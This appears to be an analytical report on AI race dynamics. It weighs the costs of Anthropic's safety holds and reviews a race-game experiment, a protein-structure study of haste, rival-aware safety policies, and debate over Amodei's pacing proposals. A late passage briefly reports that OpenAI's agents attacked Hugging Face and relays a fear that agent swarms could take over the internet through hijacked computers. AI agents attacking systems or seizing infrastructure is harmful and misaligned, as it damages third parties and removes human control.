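| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | 7 weeks | 86% | About 250% |
| Between American companies, taking "a few months" as three | 13 weeks | 46% | 133% |
| Open models behind closed ones | 4 months | 35% | 100% |
| American companies ahead of Chinese ones | 6 to 12 months | 12–23% | 33–67% |

On these figures, a six-week hold lasts almost as long as a typical stay at the top but is only a small part of the American lead over China. The Mythos hold was long enough for a typical rival to catch up. Amodei accepted much of this, writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

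The seven weeks are a weak measure of a company's technical lead, however, because they only measure how soon someone releases a better model. The runner-up may have been testing that model for months, and the leader may have a stronger one it hasn't released. Anthropic had Mythos in February, but the public index couldn't reflect that until outsiders tested it.

Starting pretraining six weeks late also doesn't necessarily make the finished model six weeks late. Smaller experiments in the meantime may improve the training recipe, and the company may have more chips by then. If Anthropic's computing grows fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports for frontier training, a run that starts six weeks later can use about 20% more computing. The company could use the increase to finish the run sooner or train a better model. That would make up some of the delay relative to the original plan,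 but none relative to a rival whose computing grows just as fast.

The faster AI progresses, the further a week's delay sets a project back. After almost three months of research inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, a six-week delay would forgo as much progress as 12 weeks brought a year earlier, or 8 to 18 weeks across METR's range.

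In a race, a developer's delay matters only relative to its rivals' delays. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone. The same is true if OpenAI's September pause was long. Neither company can count on this, because a rival can resume without notice. Chinese developers and the makers of open models may also continue training while both are paused.

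The race model gives a rough idea of when a leader can accept such a delay and still win. A leader that knows it is 13 weeks ahead of a bitter rival can take six weeks of precautions, and one that is seven weeks ahead can only just do so. Anthropic accepted the full six weeks, so either it believed its lead was long enough or it was willing to risk losing that lead. Teams in the model never take that risk, because they choose only what is best for themselves.

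### What waiting cost

The first hold was probably the most expensive. Anthropic finished training the original Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race, so he decided to continue testing the model internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and a race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

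In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. So a careful developer can lose a market as it forms and still return to the technical frontier within two years. Holding back a release may also do the most commercial damage when customers are first choosing among a new kind of product, and such periods are rare.

Later holds also gave rivals an opportunity. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, while the public was waiting for Mythos. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic faced less competition. It had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models followed on 9 November. thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until the next Astra. This is one commentator's ranking, but it fits the claim that a developer's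 restraint helps its competitors.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less restrained rivals. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, six weeks is almost a quarter of its main earning period.

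Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. If it continued to grow at that rate but everything happened six weeks later than planned, revenue at any moment would be about 16% lower, a loss of roughly $2.7 billion in a quarter of that size. This is an extreme case, because one late training run doesn't delay the company's existing products or its sales staff. The loss would be greater only if customers left in the meantime and never came back.

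The published results show no such loss. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when it paused some training, but thezvi attributes the slowdown to models that customers disliked, a problem with data retention and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also paused training that quarter and still launched Astra, which took business from Anthropic. Pretraining comes months before a release, so the November delay can't affect sales until 2027.

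The share price is no better a measure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, which Tech Trenches takes as proof that investors didn't see six weeks as a cost. But MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

That buying could have hidden a fall caused by the delay. The rise was about 7% in the morning and 11% in the early afternoon, which could reflect growing demand from index funds or investors slowly warming to the essay. The price was already unstable, having dropped to $73.85 on 25 November and recovered by 24% before Amodei published anything. Investors had also known since October that a training run was late.

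Holding back a release may even bring in business. Nolan suggested in April that calling Mythos too dangerous to release could pay off for Anthropic in the long run. The claim drew the attention of governments and banks and gave the company a reason to work closely with large software makers. Investors valued Anthropic at around $380 billion then and at $965 billion in its last private funding round. The hold can't have hurt the company badly, but revenue was growing so fast that the rise in value doesn't show that the hold helped.

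OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 is equally hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times links it to mounting safety risks. Yeni Şafak reports that the company first wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can know exactly what a hold achieved, because nobody can see what would have happened if the same model had been released on the original date. The outcome of the actual release is a poor substitute. Tests showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less capable than Anthropic's staff had feared, so an earlier launch would probably have done no harm. The week's delay was still useful because the staff didn't know this before the tests, which could have confirmed their fears.

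Mythos posed a real danger, but the effect of an earlier release is still uncertain. Criminals might have used the model to break into systems before anyone had repaired them, but many more defenders would also have had it and might have found and fixed the same flaws sooner. The restricted release favoured defenders by giving selected partners a head start. How much damage it prevented depends on what attackers would have done with the model and how soon they could have got a similar one elsewhere.

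The commercial gain from releasing a model sooner is just as uncertain. A developer may not have enough chips to offer a very large model to everyone, and then it loses little by holding the model back for safety. A launch may also be delayed for several reasons at once, as OpenAI's open-weight model was. Rivals also respond to releases. If Anthropic had launched Claude in 2022, OpenAI might have released ChatGPT sooner, and Anthropic might have gained less than the billions it is supposed to have lost.

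Developers that held back are hard to compare with developers that didn't, because developers hold back the models that worry them, which are often their most capable. The leading American companies also paused at about the same time in 2026, after similar incidents, which leaves few unaffected rivals to compare them with.

The list of holds is also incomplete, because it includes only those that developers chose to announce or had to disclose to investors. A company might not disclose a hold that exposes a weakness, and it has no reason to announce that it considered a hold and decided against it.

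### Whether anyone can check the dates

Tech Trenches argues against taking the November delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and the new Fable and Mythos models came out ten days before the shares began trading.

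The same article argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with launches and fundraising, although it admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. This is the weaker part of its argument, because Anthropic releases models every few weeks and spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares, so almost any warning would fall close to one or the other. The continued releases aren't evidence against the delay either, since those models had finished pretraining before the delay began.

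The point about verification is stronger. It applies fully to training runs, which outsiders can't observe, and less to releases, since anyone can see that a model isn't on sale. Even then, outsiders must trust the developer about the planned date and the reason for the delay, unless it announced the date in advance, as OpenAI did in July 2025.

Anthropic's S-1 provides some independent support. Because a false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk, Tech Trenches itself believes that the company moved something. But the description of the delay as "more than a month" gives neither the original date nor the new one. Anthropic might also have started late anyway, because it lacked chips or the research wasn't ready.

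Outside evaluators could supply the missing evidence. According to Johnson, Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with what it calls "employee-like access". In a commentary on Amodei's essay, thezvi objects that the companies aren't delivering all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its study of the company's progress, according to Tech Trenches.

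Confirming a date would reveal much less than that evidence did. An evaluator could record the planned start of a training run in advance and later publish when it began. To check the 14-day rule, the evaluator would have to examine which jobs used the new model and decide which counted as safety work. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could make that decision. Tech Trenches points out that his essay doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a record of how Anthropic used the model.

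## Whether competition makes developers less careful

In the race model, a leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is. Several AI companies held back releases or training runs in 2025 and 2026 despite close rivals, so competition doesn't make developers drop every precaution. They may still take fewer than they would without competitors, but nobody can observe how a frontier developer would act in that situation, so the best available evidence is indirect.

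### A race game for small stakes

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers act as rival technology companies online. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 100 points worth £2:

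| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These numbers follow from Han and colleagues' earlier model of a race in steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

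Only players who won or tied could be penalized for choosing Unsafe. Their chance of losing everything they had earned in the race was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

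The expected earnings in a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, show what the players were up against:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
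| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Two careful players earn 59 points each, but either can raise their own score to about 100 by choosing Unsafe once, because a half-step lead is enough to win the whole prize. This works even when the maximum risk is 90%, because one Unsafe round in nine creates only a 10% risk. Two equally able teams in the race model face the same temptation, because either can win by cutting precautions very slightly.

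### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. At 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had a 50% chance of losing everything. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

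Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain the higher rate. But this group played on later dates, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups, so the difference may also come from who was playing.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. In the two most detailed versions of the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the rival had chosen it. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

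The researchers found this pattern after their planned comparisons failed, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. It is also weaker in the type of analysis they planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. In that analysis, the odds rise by only a third, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 6% of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step ahead lowered a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%. This result is narrowly statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that leaves out what the player did in the first round (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead instead raised the estimated chance to about 54%.

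Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so reckless players tend to be in the lead. This hides any tendency for a lead to make people careful. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start. That would also be closer to the race model, where a team's lead comes from its ability.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which virtual players always play Safe, always play Unsafe, open with Safe and then copy the rival, or open with Unsafe and then copy the rival. The model roughly reproduces the differences among the groups. But the researchers chose these four strategies after seeing how people had played, so the fit only weakly supports the explanation.

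### What a £2 prize can show

The experiment can't measure how much competition reduces care, because every player had a rival and the rules of the contest never changed. Measuring this would require a comparison group that earned the same rewards without racing anyone.

The setback also differed from the disaster in the race model because it hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the model, a disaster would ruin both teams, so a weaker team has a reason to let a careful rival win. In the experiment, a player who stayed Safe against a constantly Unsafe rival earned about 5 points whether or not the rival later lost everything. The game therefore provides little evidence about how people behave when one player's risk could ruin everyone.

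Players had about £2 to lose, so they could treat a setback as part of the fun. Larger stakes might make people more cautious, but they might also make losing to a rival more painful. Companies also have boards, lawyers, employees and reputations. Fernández Domingos and Han say their game leaves out regulation and reputation, among other things.

The game does offer some evidence that people who see a rival take risks may start taking them too, even if they aren't especially fond of risk. That habit could matter in a real race, but a developer has to see a rival's carelessness to copy it, and outsiders see much less of a company's safety work than these players saw of each other's choices.

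### Biologists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Their field has an objective score for how well each team did its work, which AI lacks. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to study how competition affects quality.

Their main data are 20,434 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, each the first structure of its protein. To find a structure, a biologist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the model usually gives a better structure, but it also gives a rival more time to publish first.

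Hill and Stein measured three things for each structure:

- **Competition:** whether a second team had already submitted a near-identical protein when the first team's structure became public. About 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories were in such a race.
- **Speed:** the time between collecting the X-ray data and submitting the structure. This misses the work of growing the crystals, which can take longest.
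- **Quality:** an index of how fine the detail in the data is, how well the model fits data set aside for checking, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles.

They couldn't observe how much competition a team feared, so they estimated how much attention each protein was likely to attract. They did this by predicting the citations of its paper from facts known before the work began, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. As expected, more important proteins attracted more rivals. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, where the rate was about 6%.

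Teams finished the important proteins about two and a half months (11%) sooner, but the quality of the resulting structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. In the resolution of the X-ray data, that is a loss of about a third of an ångström (one ten-billionth of a metre). The average structure has a resolution of 2.2 ångströms, and drug designers generally need 2.5 or lower, so a loss of this size can make a structure much less useful to them.

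### Haste or harder proteins?

Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about 10%, which suggests the gap isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the important ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, so the gap doesn't seem to be fully explained by careless scientists being drawn to famous problems. In the same comparison, the difference in speed became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

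Their best comparison uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for ordinary laboratories, so they had much less reason to worry about coming second. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the ordinary laboratories did worse work on important ones.

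| Change from the least to the most important proteins | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About 2.5 months less | Nearly 2 months more |
| Quality, in standard deviations | About 0.65 lower | About 0.26 lower |

The drop of 0.26 in the less competitive groups may mean that important proteins really are somewhat harder. If so, competition explains the remaining 0.4, or more if those groups also felt some pressure to be first.

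Structures that were actually in a race took about five months less than others but were of practically the same quality, which fits less well with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that biologists respond to the threat of a rival, and that whether one turns up is a poor measure of that threat. This is plausible, but it means the finding on quality depends on using a protein's importance or human origin as a proxy for competition.

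They also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields. Those who read that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment makes this good evidence of cause and effect, although the scientists were only saying what they would do on an imaginary project.

### How far proteins resemble AI

The study supports a central part of the race model, that skilled professionals do less careful work when they fear a rival. It also suggests that the reward for being first causes much of this, since teams that used the same methods but had less to gain from being first took more time over important proteins. This is an argument for narrowing the gap between winning and losing in AI development, for example with a windfall clause.

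The biologists still took some care, however. They saved weeks or months on work that took well over a year, and most of their structures were usable for many purposes.

Haste has different consequences in structural biology than in AI development. A poor protein structure mostly inconveniences whoever needs it later, and another team can replace it. Hill and Stein find that later work eventually recovers most of the lost quality, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The scientist who rushed therefore bears little of the harm. An AI developer who expected any disaster they caused to kill them too would have a much stronger reason to be careful, so the comparison works best for smaller AI failures that mostly harm outsiders.

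Quality is also much easier to measure in biology, where teams rushed even though other scientists can look up a structure's scores. Rivals, customers and regulators can't look up a comparable score for whether an AI model might act against its developer's wishes, so a company that skips work on that danger is less likely to be caught. This makes the biology results more worrying for AI, but the fact that a disaster would harm every developer makes them less so. Neither effect has been quantified, and the 0.4 standard deviations can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

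### Safety policies that mention rivals

Companies don't publish how careful they would have been without competitors, but two of them have written competitors into their safety policies.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the revision, says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to "still keep safeguards at a level more protective".

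Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject recommendations on safe deployment without any outsider's agreement, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI describes this framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document on its legal obligations.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

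This is close to the race model's result for public information, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. OpenAI's clause instead depends on what a rival does, which resembles the players' tendency to respond to an Unsafe choice with one of their own. Both companies planned for competition to affect their precautions, but the policies don't show that it has already done so. Nine months after weakening its pledge, Anthropic chose to postpone a pretraining run even though it had close rivals.

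There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a dangerous system is already on sale, a careful company that withdraws may lose its customers and influence without making anyone safer. In the race model, too, a team gains nothing from being careful if it is certain to lose. A company under pressure may also break a promise that makes no allowance for rivals.

If several developers reason this way, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards, and the others would only have to be more careful than the least careful company. OpenAI's test of overall risk offers limited protection, because a second dangerous system may seem to add little risk once the first is available. The requirement to announce any adjustment is more useful, because it would at least let rivals and governments see what had happened.

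### Rivals who want to slow down

By September 2026, the head of one leading company, Amodei (2026), had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom" and that companies needed to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they are safe. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026.

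*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, both responded favourably. Rivals could still push each other into carelessness despite this reaction, because a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei's plan follows the same logic. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The second step limits the rate of progress and requires the companies to coordinate, and the third extends coordination to authoritarian governments. He argued that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a developer that slowed down alone might lose some of its advantage.

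He argued that it made sense to slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown made little sense before such systems existed, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from weaker models.

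The endorsements may therefore reflect greater fear of a disaster rather than weaker competition. Leaders who take the danger more seriously should want more precautions even if their rivals are as close as before. Actual delays are better evidence that developers will accept a disadvantage than endorsements are.

### The race to the top

Amodei also argues that competition can make companies more careful. His November 2026 essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push the others to adopt it. He explicitly distinguishes this from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

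His main example is hiring. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few recruits do this, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Companies can also copy published safety methods, and detailed reports on risks can help the public oversee the industry.

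This could work even among companies that care only about winning. Suppose a precaution delays a developer by two weeks but attracts engineers who save it three. The developer gains a week, and its rivals have a reason to copy the precaution. Once they all adopt it, nobody has a hiring advantage, but a company that dropped it would lose recruits. Companies keep the precaution as long as engineers care about it and can tell whether a company is following it.

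The second condition limits which practices can spread. A job candidate can find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but would have much more difficulty learning how thoroughly it checks a model during training, or whether it would stop if it found something alarming. Precautions that take months are also less likely than quick ones to help recruitment enough to make up for the lost time.

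Amodei calls these effects "very strong" but gives no figures and names no practice that a rival adopted after losing candidates. As Anthropic's head, he sees more of its recruitment than outsiders do, but he also has an interest in believing that the company improves its industry. Records of which offers candidates declined, and why, would make the claim much easier to test.

### Objections to Anthropic's role

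Amodei acknowledges a drawback of Anthropic's strategy. Being in the lead gives a company more influence over others' practices, but it also accelerates the field. More harshly, thezvi writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. He considers the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. If he is right, spreading them does little to make up for a faster race.

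thezvi also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others from second place. This is a good objection to using the race to the top as a reason for staying ahead. It is less decisive against Anthropic's whole strategy, because Amodei thinks the influence is weaker from behind, and nobody knows how much weaker.

thezvi likes the hiring mechanism but doubts some of the signals companies get from it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, since the company looks for people who fit its culture. A rival that hears this praise may overestimate how much the practices matter to recruits. thezvi still thinks the effect is usually good, and the rival's mistake could even help spread precautions until the rival notices it.

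Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, which he saw as winning the race at the time. A general slowdown does tend to protect whoever is ahead. But Altman and Musk also welcomed the plan, even though Karpf considered their companies to be behind. Either they also saw some advantage for themselves, or their approval committed them to very little.

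Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would be tempted to apply for one. If people invested in Anthropic paid them similar salaries, they would hardly be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

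Karpf also accused Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei later proposed a law in his November essay. In a passage thezvi quotes, he wrote that companies that comply with the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He also wanted states to remain free, in most areas, to pass stricter rules than the federal government. These positions answer part of Karpf's charge, but they don't settle who would employ the evaluators or what would happen if a company ignored them.

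Embedded evaluators are so far the clearest case of a safety practice spreading from one rival to another. OpenAI committed to them soon after Anthropic did. But letting evaluators in delays a developer much less than postponing a training run. The competition that helped spread the practice also restricts how much the evaluators can see, because their access is limited partly to protect trade secrets that competition makes valuable.
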